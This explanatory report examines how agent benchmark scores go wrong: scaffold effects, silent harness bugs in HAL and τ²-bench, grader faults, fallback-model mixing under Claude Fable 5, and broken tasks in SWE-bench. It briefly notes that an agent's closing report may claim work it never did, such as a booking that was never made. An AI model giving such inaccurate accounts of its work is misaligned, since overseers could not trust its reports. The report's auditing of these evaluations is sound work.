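# How reliable are the results reported by and about AI agents? Evaluation bugs, counting errors and how they are caught

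## What happens between an agent's run and a published score?

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running code, searching the web, editing files or changing a customer's booking. It chooses each action based on the result of the last. Researchers and companies measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent did each one. The result is usually a pass rate, the share of tasks the agent did correctly. Pass rates appear on public leaderboards, in research papers and in companies' announcements of new models.

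A published pass rate comes at the end of a chain of software and human work. Some faults in that chain stop a program and print a warning, but others, called silent errors, produce a plausible number and no error message. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns evaluators that bugs can change results without showing in the aggregate statistics.

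### The model and the scaffold

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a file or send an email by itself. The software around it, called the scaffold, does that and also supplies a working memory and the loop that keeps the job going. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) define the scaffold in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* as the prompts, tools and control logic that allow a language model to solve such tasks.

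*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold combines the user's request with its own instructions and sends the text to the model. The model returns either a tool request, such as one to list the files in a folder, or a message for the user. If it returns a tool request, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. One job can take hundreds of these rounds. It ends when the model returns a message without another tool request, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". That message is the agent's own account of its work and does not prove that the file exists.

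The scaffold also controls what the model can see. A model accepts only a limited amount of text, so on a long job the scaffold must either drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. Such choices can change scores greatly. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a nonprofit's report on a benchmark of puzzle games, the best scores for one model were 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concludes that benchmarks rarely measure models in isolation. A score reflects both the model and the scaffold, even when a table names only the model.

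The word "harness" has two meanings in this field. OpenAI and ARC Prize use it for the scaffold, so the "Standard harness" and "Provider Adapter harness" in ARC Prize's testing policy are both scaffolds. Other researchers use it for the software that runs the test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the "agent harness (or scaffold)" from the "evaluation harness". From here on, "scaffold" means the software that turns a model into an agent, and "harness" means the software that runs an agent on a benchmark, calls the grader and records the results.

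The distinction helps in judging whether a low score is fair. It is fair if the scaffold loses track of its files, because that will probably happen for a paying customer too, but not if the harness loses a result, because that error affects only the score.

### One task from start to finish

TAU-bench Airline is a benchmark of 50 customer-service tasks in which an agent changes flight reservations for a customer played by a second language model. Each task comes with a reference solution, which is the answer, patch or sequence of actions that the benchmark's authors treat as correct. For an airline task, it is a sequence of actions on the airline's database.

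The harness first gives the agent its instructions, its tools and a fresh copy of the database. The fresh copy matters because, as Anthropic points out, leftover files or cached data from earlier attempts can make several tasks fail for the same reason, one that has little to do with the agent. The agent talks to the customer, looks up the reservation and changes it. Meanwhile, the harness records the messages, actions and tool results in order, in a record called the trajectory.

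Liu (2026) explains in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that TAU-bench computes a result only after the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or the simulated customer answers a message with an agreed stop signal. A grader, which can be code, a model or a person, then decides whether the agent did the task correctly. TAU-bench uses code that resets the data, carries out the reference actions and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left behind. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent may close with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

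Graders differ between benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real bug reports from software projects, then runs each project's tests on the agent's fix. The fix passes only if the tests that failed before now succeed and the rest still do. Research reports have no such tests, so evaluators have a language model grade them against a list of written criteria, or ask an expert. Grading with code is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject a good answer in an unexpected form. A language model handles free text better, but its verdicts vary, and people have to check them against human judgement.

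A case in Anthropic's guide shows how much a score can depend on the grader. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published computational research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the bugs and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Anthropic gives only one figure for both changes together, so the whole 53-point increase cannot be attributed to bad grading.

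The harness stores the verdict, usually as a one or a zero, and a script averages the tasks. Even this step leaves room for choice, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators who run several attempts can report:

- pass@1, the chance of success on a single attempt;
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds;
- pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

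Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of independent attempts at every task. Its pass^3 is then 0.75³, or about 42%, and its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The same set of trajectories can therefore be correctly reported as 42%, 75% or 98%, and a reader who does not know the formula cannot interpret the number. ARC Prize avoids part of this problem by using a single run without averaging, but its score does not show how much a second run would differ.

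The last step is publication. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public site run by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, a single command adds an evaluation's result to the table. In other places, a person copies the number into a slide, blog post or news story and may leave out the test conditions. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared scores from two different scaffolds without telling readers.

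### Three kinds of claim

A single run can give rise to three claims, and a check that settles one of them may leave the others open.

The agent first writes a work report, its own account of what it did and established, which may be one line about a booking or ten pages about an experiment. A reviewer can check the report against the job's records to see, for example, whether the file exists, whether the tests ran, and whether the number in the text matches the number in the output.

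A leaderboard score is a claim that an agent passed a certain share of a benchmark's tasks under that benchmark's rule. Checking the outcome of a single task, such as one customer's reservation, is not enough to verify it. A reviewer needs the stored verdicts and trajectories to check whether every run reached the grader, whether the grader applied its rule correctly, and whether the average matches the verdicts.

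A company's announcement generally compares its model's score with that of a rival's model or the company's previous one. The comparison can mislead even when both scores are correct, because one agent may have had a better scaffold or more attempts. The way to check is to trace each score back to its source and compare the test conditions.

One of these claims can be false while another is true. An agent may report a booking it never made, and the grader then correctly fails it. Anthropic describes a different case on τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the intended solution, and it failed the task. The harness recorded the correct verdict under the grading rule, but that verdict was a poor description of how well the agent served the customer.

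### An invented example with 50 tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks and solves 30, so its true pass rate is 60%. In 10 of the solved runs, the agent writes a closing message and exits without triggering the event that starts the grader. The harness has no verdict for those runs and stores them as failures.

| What happened in the run | Runs | Stored as |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, and the grader ran | 20 | pass |
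| Solved, but the grader never ran | 10 | fail |
| Not solved, and the grader ran | 20 | fail |

The script computes 20/50 and prints 40%. Nothing crashes, and 40% is a believable score for an agent. If a rival solves 25 tasks and all its runs reach the grader, it scores 50% and ranks higher on the leaderboard, although it is the weaker agent.

Running the test again would not correct the score, because the scaffold ends its conversations the same way each time. Further runs would settle around 40% and make the wrong figure look more precise.

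Publishing the graded fraction, the share of an agent's runs that reached the grader, would reveal the problem. Here it is 40 of 50, or 80%. The missing 20% could all be failures or all be successes, so the true pass rate is between 40% and 60%. More generally, if the harness stores ungraded runs as failures and the grader judged the other runs correctly, the true rate is between *p* and *p* + (1 − *g*), where *p* is the published pass rate and *g* is the graded fraction. Liu recommends printing the graded fraction beside every score, after finding an agent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard whose runs reached the grader only about half the time.

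Some evaluators exclude broken runs. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) counts a trajectory as valid when the agent passes, fails or times out with no infrastructure or runtime error. This rule is sensible for crashes but would help less in the invented example. Excluding the 10 ungraded runs gives 20/40, or 50%, which is still too low because all 10 succeeded. A filter that looks for errors might well keep those runs, since they raised none. Someone has to grade them to get the score back to 60%.

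### Why agent tests have more places for error

In a question-and-answer test, a grader typically compares the model's answer with a reference once, in one piece of code. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, note that a mismatch as small as the spacing in a prompt can shift a model's score considerably. The grading code in such tests seldom depends on what the model did before it answered, but an agent's grading does depend on its earlier actions. El Filali and Bedar caution that an agent's failure may then reflect an ambiguous task or a broken harness rather than a lack of ability.

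Liu identifies four places where the extra exposure arises, based on evidence from two public leaderboards. The expectation that other leaderboards have similar faults is based on how the software works, not on a survey, but the mechanisms are common.

The invented example concerns the end of the run. Benchmark authors write their grading trigger with certain agents in mind, and a scaffold built a year later may end its conversations differently.

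Logging can also introduce errors. A single call to a model passes through the scaffold, then a general-purpose software library, then the model provider's client program, and modern logging tools can record it at each layer. A script that adds up every entry may count one call twice, and the mistake isn't visible in the resulting token or dollar total.

Grading can also add actions to the record of an agent's run. A grader may replay the reference actions in the same software environment that the agent used, to work out what the database should look like. If that environment logs every action, the log will include the grader's actions as well as the agent's. Anyone who later studies the trajectory may then mistake the grader's actions for the agent's.

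Finally, maintainers correct tests or loosen criteria after scores have been published, and a leaderboard may go on showing a score from February beside one from July as though the same grader had produced both. The obvious remedy is a re-grade, scoring the saved trajectories again with the newer code or criteria. Liu treats a re-grade as a new measurement because its result is correct only if the new code reads the old files correctly.

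## How does evaluation software give wrong scores without an error message?

Liu looked for such faults on two public leaderboards, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and the τ²-bench leaderboard, and found four. HAL publishes its logs as encrypted archives with a script to decrypt them, and τ²-bench keeps trajectories in its public code repository. Liu recomputed the published numbers from these records and compared the results, without running any new agents or calling a model, then repeated the HAL calculations with separately written code.

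Carelessness doesn't explain the results. The HAL team set out to give researchers a shared harness free of common implementation bugs. In December 2025, it withdrew all results for one scaffold after finding test tasks among the scaffold's worked examples, according to the leaderboard's page, *TAU-bench Airline*.

### Costs that count some calls twice

HAL reports the cost of each evaluation beside its accuracy. When a model call passes through both a general-purpose wrapper and the provider's client program, HAL's logging library makes two entries, one nested inside the other. Both contain the same response and the same number of tokens, the short pieces of text that providers charge for. HAL's script adds up the tokens in every entry, so it counts the cost of the call twice.

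Adding up every log entry ensures that no call is missed, but it counts a call twice if the call leaves two entries, which depends on the scaffold and the provider. Liu compared HAL's totals with totals that counted each call once for 134 evaluations, each a single agent's run through a whole benchmark. HAL's total was exactly double the correct one in 70 evaluations and correct in 46. Across the 133 evaluations whose logs include token counts, the reported costs were 36.5% too high.

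For example, HAL lists a cost of $149.98 for running Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 airline tasks with high reasoning and the Tool-Calling scaffold, but the logs support only $74.99. The higher figure doesn't stand out because the same page lists two evaluations of Claude Opus 4 at $150.15 and $150.29.

The script doubled only some of the costs, so it could change the agents' order from cheapest to most expensive, which doubling every cost would not have done. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, all ten evaluations with the simplest scaffold had correct costs, while most of those with the other two scaffolds showed about twice the true amount. HAL also marks an agent as "Pareto optimal" when no other agent is cheaper without being less accurate, or more accurate without costing more. Uneven doubling can cause an agent that deserves this mark to lose it.

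Liu points out that Kapoor and colleagues on the HAL team removed these duplicate logging entries before analysing their transcripts, but the script that fills the cost column does not remove them.

### An agent graded half the time

HAL ran nine models on TAU-bench Airline with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, written for this benchmark, and HAL's own Generalist, meant for any task. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and it scored lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could easily conclude that all-purpose agents do much worse on specialised work.

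The gap came from how the Generalist ends a conversation. TAU-bench grades a run only after a closing tool call or the customer's stop signal, which is reasonable because a grader should judge finished work. The Generalist works through its own loop, sends the customer one last message and exits. If it has transferred the customer to a human, the transfer triggers grading. Otherwise, the simulated customer usually doesn't answer the unexpected message with the stop signal, no further step follows, and the harness records a zero.

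As a result, the grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded runs typically stopped after nine actions with a message to the customer, and none had hit a step limit. Because so many runs were ungraded, the Generalist's published accuracy was 0.30, but its true accuracy could have been anywhere from 0.30 to 0.79.

Liu found the actual value by replaying the agent's actions from each ungraded run on a fresh database and applying the benchmark's rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose to 0.43, Tool-Calling's hardly changed, and the overall result became a tie.

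| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, every run graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
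| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The Generalist ties only on average, and it still trails with seven of the nine models. Five of those gaps are three points or less, and large leads with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash offset the larger losses with o3 and DeepSeek R1. The small gaps could be chance, because each model's Generalist score comes from only 40 to 82 runs. The upward shift is much better established because it appears for every model.

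The new scores are open to objection because most of the gain comes from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. On those tasks, TAU-bench passes any run that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing useful. But Tool-Calling had been scored by this rule all along, so applying it to both scaffolds makes the comparison fairer. On tasks that require a change to the database, doing nothing fails, and there the Generalist's accuracy rose less, from 0.28 to 0.33. That increase comes from 23 runs that HAL had recorded as failures even though the agent had made the required change.

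The two scaffolds also differ in ways unrelated to grading. Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the model's instructions, whereas the Generalist has to open a file to read it, and the two have different step limits. Any remaining gap for a particular model may reflect these differences.

### The grader's actions in the agent's record

Liu had to resolve another fault before identifying which runs the grader had reached. TAU-bench's grader resets the database and carries out the reference actions in the agent's own software environment. This is the most faithful method because the same code processes the agent's actions and the reference actions. But the environment lists every action, including the grader's, and HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions.

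Liu separated the grader's actions from the agent's by comparing each list with the tool calls in the model's logged output. The grader's actions appeared in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the record still showed the complete correct sequence.

This fault doesn't affect the published accuracy, but it damages the archive for anyone who uses it to study or train agents. Liu checked by replaying the stored actions for tasks with at least two reference actions. Replaying the full record reproduced the original verdict 70% of the time, compared with 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

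Deleting the end of each record isn't enough to clean it. When the Generalist transferred a customer to a human colleague, the harness added the agent's closing message after the grader had finished, so the grader's actions ended up in the middle of the record.

### Grading the answer key

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that the same reset also produced wrong scores in a harness built for a different study. After TAU-bench's grader runs the reference actions, it does not restore the agent's database. TAU-bench's own software avoids this problem because it fingerprints the agent's database before the reset and uses the verdict from that first grading. Chen's harness graded each run again after the conversation ended. By then the environment contained the reference solution's database, so the grader was comparing the correct answer with itself.

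An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could pass the database check this way. Other developers had already reported that the grader altered the environment, but TAU-bench had no stated rule about who may read the environment or when, so a second call to the grader looked harmless.

Chen had 4,320 saved runs, in which four agents attempted 30 retail tasks under varying conditions. Replaying each agent's tool calls on a clean database cut the number of runs that passed the database check from 4,194 to 2,883. The overall success rate, which also requires the agent to give the customer certain information, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. All 1,244 runs whose overall result changed went from pass to fail, which fits a bug that replaces the agent's answer with the correct one.

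| Agent | Original success rate | Corrected success rate | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |

The original gap of 0.3 points between the top two agents was too small to show which was better. In the corrected results, Qwen3.7-Plus leads DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 8.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 16, but Qwen3.7-Plus is not statistically distinguishable from Qwen3.8-Max. The fault had inflated the weaker agents' scores most and hidden a real difference near the top.

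There is good evidence that the replay was faithful. All 33,402 tool responses matched the saved ones character for character. The 137 runs that had ended at the step limit, and so never reached the faulty path, kept their original database verdicts. Even 65.5% may be somewhat too high, because Chen did not change the benchmark's text check, which accepts a required number when it appears inside a longer one.

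Chen also deliberately broke graders to test how easily an evaluator could catch such faults. Chen tried 21 faulty versions on TAU-bench's retail and airline domains and on a small artificial one. In 57 of the resulting combinations, tests could tell the broken grader from the original. Chen's full set of checks caught 54 of these. Grading the same run twice and comparing the verdicts caught none, since a broken grader can give the same wrong verdict every time.

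All three misses came from one kind of fault, a grader that suppresses its own internal errors. Chen's check was supposed to confirm that the grader cleaned up after an error, but it detected no error and recorded the test as not applicable. Because Chen designed both the faults and the checks, catching 54 of 57 faults does not show how many unknown faults the checks would find.

### Re-grading old trajectories

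After a grader is corrected, the scores it has already produced can be recomputed. τ²-bench has a command that re-grades saved trajectories with newer grading code. Liu installed four versions of the benchmark and re-graded public files under each, varying the code and the task data separately to see which had changed the scores.

Release 1.0.1 fixed the grading of banking tasks. The maintainers announced that old and new scores were not comparable and published the leaderboard before and after. They expected the fixes to raise scores, except for one corrected answer that could turn a pass into a failure. Liu found no passes that became failures. The fixes still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise comparisons among 17 entries and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The maintainers handled this well, but any paper that had copied the earlier table was left with an outdated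 ranking.

Release 1.0.0 changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Its list of changes included the fixes but no warning that new scores would not be comparable with old ones. When Liu applied the new criteria to four older files containing 800 runs, 77 verdicts changed, some in each direction. The changes in the models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

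A third re-grade went badly wrong on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the customer has tools too, such as the settings on a phone. Some evaluations use a "solo" mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer and operates the customer's tools itself. The re-grading command identifies solo files by one agent name, but four files in the repository came from a closely related solo agent with a different name. The command treated them as ordinary conversations and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools.

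Every replayed call to one of those tools returned a "not found" message. Release 1.0.1 had made replay more lenient so that old files would remain usable after tools changed. The command printed a warning for each failed call, continued with a database that lacked the changes those calls would have made, and reported a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. A companion file with the recognised agent name kept its recorded score, which suggests that the name check was the cause.

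Replay can fail in other ways. τ²-bench avoids the leftover database problem in Chen's harness because it replays the agent's actions and the reference actions in separate, newly built environments. But Chen cites reports of tools whose answers depend on the time, so a replay produces different messages from the original conversation. Other tools change the database and then report an error. Strict replay may reject such a run, while lenient replay may give the agent credit for a database it never produced.

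### What the maintainers corrected

Liu reported the three HAL faults on September 3, 2026. On October 7, a HAL maintainer replied that the team had found the same three faults in its own copy of the records. By then, the leaderboard included notes dated October 5, which say that the cost column counts some responses twice and that the excess varies between rows. The notes also describe the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's, and tell people who download the records to remove the reference actions first.

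The confirmation was quick and full, but it did not change the numbers. On November 3, HAL had not yet recalculated its costs, and the archives still contained the grader's actions. HAL had archived its code repository in July and had already stopped adding new models. Anyone who downloaded the records in August or copied a cost into a paper will not see the notes.

The faults in the underlying benchmarks had received less attention. By the same date, the maintainers of TAU-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the solo-mode check was waiting for approval. Until the maintainers accept the fix, the re-grading command can still produce scores that are wrong by as much as 82 points.

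### Verdicts and settings lost between programs

All of these faults occur where two pieces of software connect, even though each works on its own. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a simpler example from a 3,700-line harness they built to compare agents on machine-learning research tasks. One part was written in Python and another in Go, and the two interpreted a value differently, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success.

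The cause was a default, the value a program uses when it does not receive one. Defaults let programmers add a new setting without rewriting older code. In this harness, a default on one side of the join hid the verdict calculated on the other. Tests of the individual parts, tests of the parts working together and a reading of the output all missed the bug. Gilda and Gilda found it by examining the database. They don't say how much the bug raised the scores.

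Gilda and Gilda also suspected their harness when scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known result, but the scores were genuine. The language model kept choosing the same component for its solutions, and that component could do no better. An odd pattern is a good reason to look at the records, but it does not prove that the harness is broken.

Evaluation software can lose settings in the same way as verdicts. OpenAI's GPT-5 has several reasoning levels, which control how much work the model does before it answers. The research group Epoch AI tests models and combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. According to the news site Aigazine, Epoch announced in a tweet that a bug had made its software run GPT-5 at "medium" in tests labeled "high". After the fix, GPT-5 scored slightly better at the high level than before, and its scores at both levels remained at about 150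 on the index.

The bug had little effect on the score, but anyone who compared the two levels while it was active was comparing medium with medium, and any difference was noise. GPT-5's unchanged score of 150 is only weak evidence that the levels are equally good, because Epoch AI defines the index's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Other settings can matter much more. Chen gave one agent the same retail tasks with its tool descriptions in English and then in Chinese. With the Chinese descriptions, the agent stopped making progress in 0.65% of runs, down from 9.8%, and its success rate was 9.6 points higher. The two sets of runs took place at different times, so language may not explain the whole difference. A leaderboard that gives only the model's name would not show which language was used or whether it was recorded incorrectly.

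### Two models under one name

Evaluators testing Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, could not always be sure which model had answered. Anthropic placed automatic filters in front of the model to catch requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's applications, including its coding agent Claude Code, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Evaluators who connected to the model directly got a refusal, unless they had chosen to have Opus 4.8 try the prompt.

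The filters had a safety purpose, and a customer may well prefer an answer from an older model to none. An evaluator, however, can count each flagged task as a failure, give it the score Opus 4.8 earned, or leave it out of the calculation.

The choice greatly changed Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The testing company Vals AI reported 93.18% with Opus 4.8 filling in, which put Fable 5 in second place. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56% and the rank was 94th, so Opus 4.8 had supplied about 38 of the 93 points. Neither score measures Fable 5's ability on the flagged questions, because it never saw them. On Vals AI's overall index, the same choice lowered the score by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who saw only that index would not have noticed the problem.

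Some evaluators disclosed the mixture. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, ranked Fable 5 first on its index with a score of 64.9 and stated that about 8% of tasks had gone to Opus 4.8. That score fairly describes the service a customer would receive with the fallback switched on. It would mislead someone who wanted to know how much better Fable 5 was than Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 handled some of the tasks counted in Fable 5's score.

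Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, used the log events to separate the two models. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over some or all of the work, and 22.0% overall. One published pass rate can therefore combine two quite different ones. The five-point difference does not measure the gap between the models, however, because the flagged tasks were mostly scientific and may have been harder or easier than the rest.

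Anthropic could also change the filters without changing the model's name. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the model scored 65.5% on a software-engineering benchmark at launch. Anthropic later withdrew the model and re-released it with a new cybersecurity filter, which sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports 54.8% for the second release. Nearly all of the loss came from debugging tasks, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The two releases scored almost the same on Mercor's benchmark of professional-services work, solving 246 and 243 of 480 tasks.

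Mercor explained the drop, but a table with one row for "Claude Fable 5" has no obvious place for both numbers. The problem recurred in September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 and found that fallback models had produced about 4% of the output.

### Which way the errors push

Several of these faults depend on what the software uses when the right value is missing. HAL's harness stored a zero when the grader had not run, which lowered the Generalist's score. τ²-bench's command replayed telecom files without the tools they needed, and scores fell sharply. Epoch's software ran a lower reasoning level than the label stated, which slightly understated GPT-5's performance. Gilda and Gilda's harness defaulted to "success", and Chen's read the reference solution's database instead of the agent's; both faults raised scores.

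The remaining cases do not all fit this pattern. HAL's double counting raised reported costs, which made some agents look like worse value, but it did not change their accuracy. The new airline criteria in τ²-bench raised some scores and lowered others, and the Fable 5 results depended on the evaluator's policy for refusals.

Errors that raise scores probably last longer than errors that lower them, because the people with the best access to the logs have less reason to complain. A developer whose agent scores 30% will want to know why, but may publish a score of 94% without asking. None of the sources measures this tendency, but it is a reason not to infer from Liu's findings that most silent errors lower scores.

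Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. Liu could audit HAL and τ²-bench only because they publish detailed records, and projects that publish less may have more or fewer errors. Three of Liu's four cases involve TAU-bench or its successor, and Chen's harness used the same grader, so the cases come mostly from one family of software and don't represent the whole field.

Liu found four faults within a few days by reading public files from projects with capable maintainers, which makes it hard to believe that such faults are rare. The mechanisms behind them are also common in other harnesses. Liu still thinks leaderboards are useful as rough guides, because none of the four faults changed which generation of models looked stronger. The danger is greater for finer comparisons, such as one scaffold against another or accuracy against cost.

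Other audits give only partial counts. Chen cites one by Gao and Zhou of 300 completed runs on the retail tasks of τ³-bench, a later benchmark in the same family. The verdict disagreed with the recorded actions in 24 of those runs, or 8%. Liu cites an audit of 50 code repositories, which found that none reported failed or skipped runs. Without those numbers, an outsider can calculate the fraction of runs that were graded only if the project publishes its logs.

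## How often are the tasks, tests and answer keys wrong?

A benchmark score can be wrong even when the harness grades every run and stores every verdict correctly, because the tasks themselves can contain mistakes. Reviewers of well-known benchmarks have found faults in anywhere from about 2% to more than 40% of the tasks. These figures are hard to compare because some reviewers examined a whole benchmark and others only the tasks that models kept failing, and reviewers differed in what they counted as a fault.

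### How a task can be faulty

The developers who originally fixed each bug wrote the tests used in SWE-bench Verified and similar coding benchmarks. They wrote the tests for one particular fix, so the tests can reject another that works equally well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a case from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the original developer wrote but the bug report doesn't mention. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error.

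In other tasks, the description leaves out part of the work. One change to SymPy, an algebra library, fixed three problems in the same function. The SWE-bench Verified task based on it describes only one of those problems, but its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

Missing requirements and overly strict tests lower scores, but tests can also be too weak, which raises them. One task in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, is to change the forum software NodeBB so that people can register with an invitation and no email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so an agent can pass even if registering without one doesn't work.

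Misleading instructions can also make agents fail unfairly. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis. Its instructions specify the file "ecg_1000hz.csv", but the reference solution reads "bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv", so an agent that follows the instructions works on the wrong data.

Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, asks which of four factors affecting a population's growth is biotic, meaning it comes from living things. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that the official answer is the destruction of the ozone layer, when it should be a sudden fall in the supply of animals to eat. Coding benchmarks can have the same problem. An early version of the program Flipt had an "is not one of"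 operator that behaved exactly like "is one of". SWE-Bench Pro took its tests from that version, so an agent that writes the operator correctly fails.

Finally, the environment may lack something the task needs. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, describe a task that tells an agent to inspect a project's history with the program Git, on a system without Git. MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long documents, included the wrong PDF under one filename, so nobody could answer the ten questions about the intended document. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected edition, drops those ten, rewords 38 defective or ambiguous questions, and corrects 58 faulty entries in the answer key. Of those entries, 26 were wrong answers to sound questions, 16 were incomplete, and 16 misstated whether the document contained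 an answer.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such faults from the older SWE-bench benchmark. Three software experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems.

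OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and picked out the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had material faults. In 49, the tests required particular details of the code. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

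The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems that the engineers examined. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the full 500, but the engineers did not examine the 362 that o3 solved reliably. Problems that models fail are much more likely to be faulty than the rest. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measures this effect on VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about images, where ten people answered each question. It treats an official answer as disputed if no more than three of the ten gave it. Of 50,000 questions, 13% had disputed answers, compared with 53% of those that every model failed.

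Reviewing only failed problems also misses weak tests, because a problem whose tests pass an incomplete fix never reaches the reviewers. The 16.4% is therefore best read as a minimum.

Models pass some of the 82 faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found evidence that some of the solutions were in models' training data. If no model could pass the faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the 80.9% that models had already reached. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

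### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

This audit started with software instead of engineers. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for every task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the 286 separately:

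- Agents based on Codex inspected each project's code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed. They repeated this several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the software's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

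The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. The engineers and agents disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents chose in 4.1%.

Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If 5% of those were broken, that would add about 22 tasks and bring the engineers' total to 37% of the benchmark. The engineers' total could also be too high, because they saw only tasks that had already been flagged as suspect, which may have made them more inclined to find fault. Mixing some unflagged tasks into the review would have helped measure both effects.

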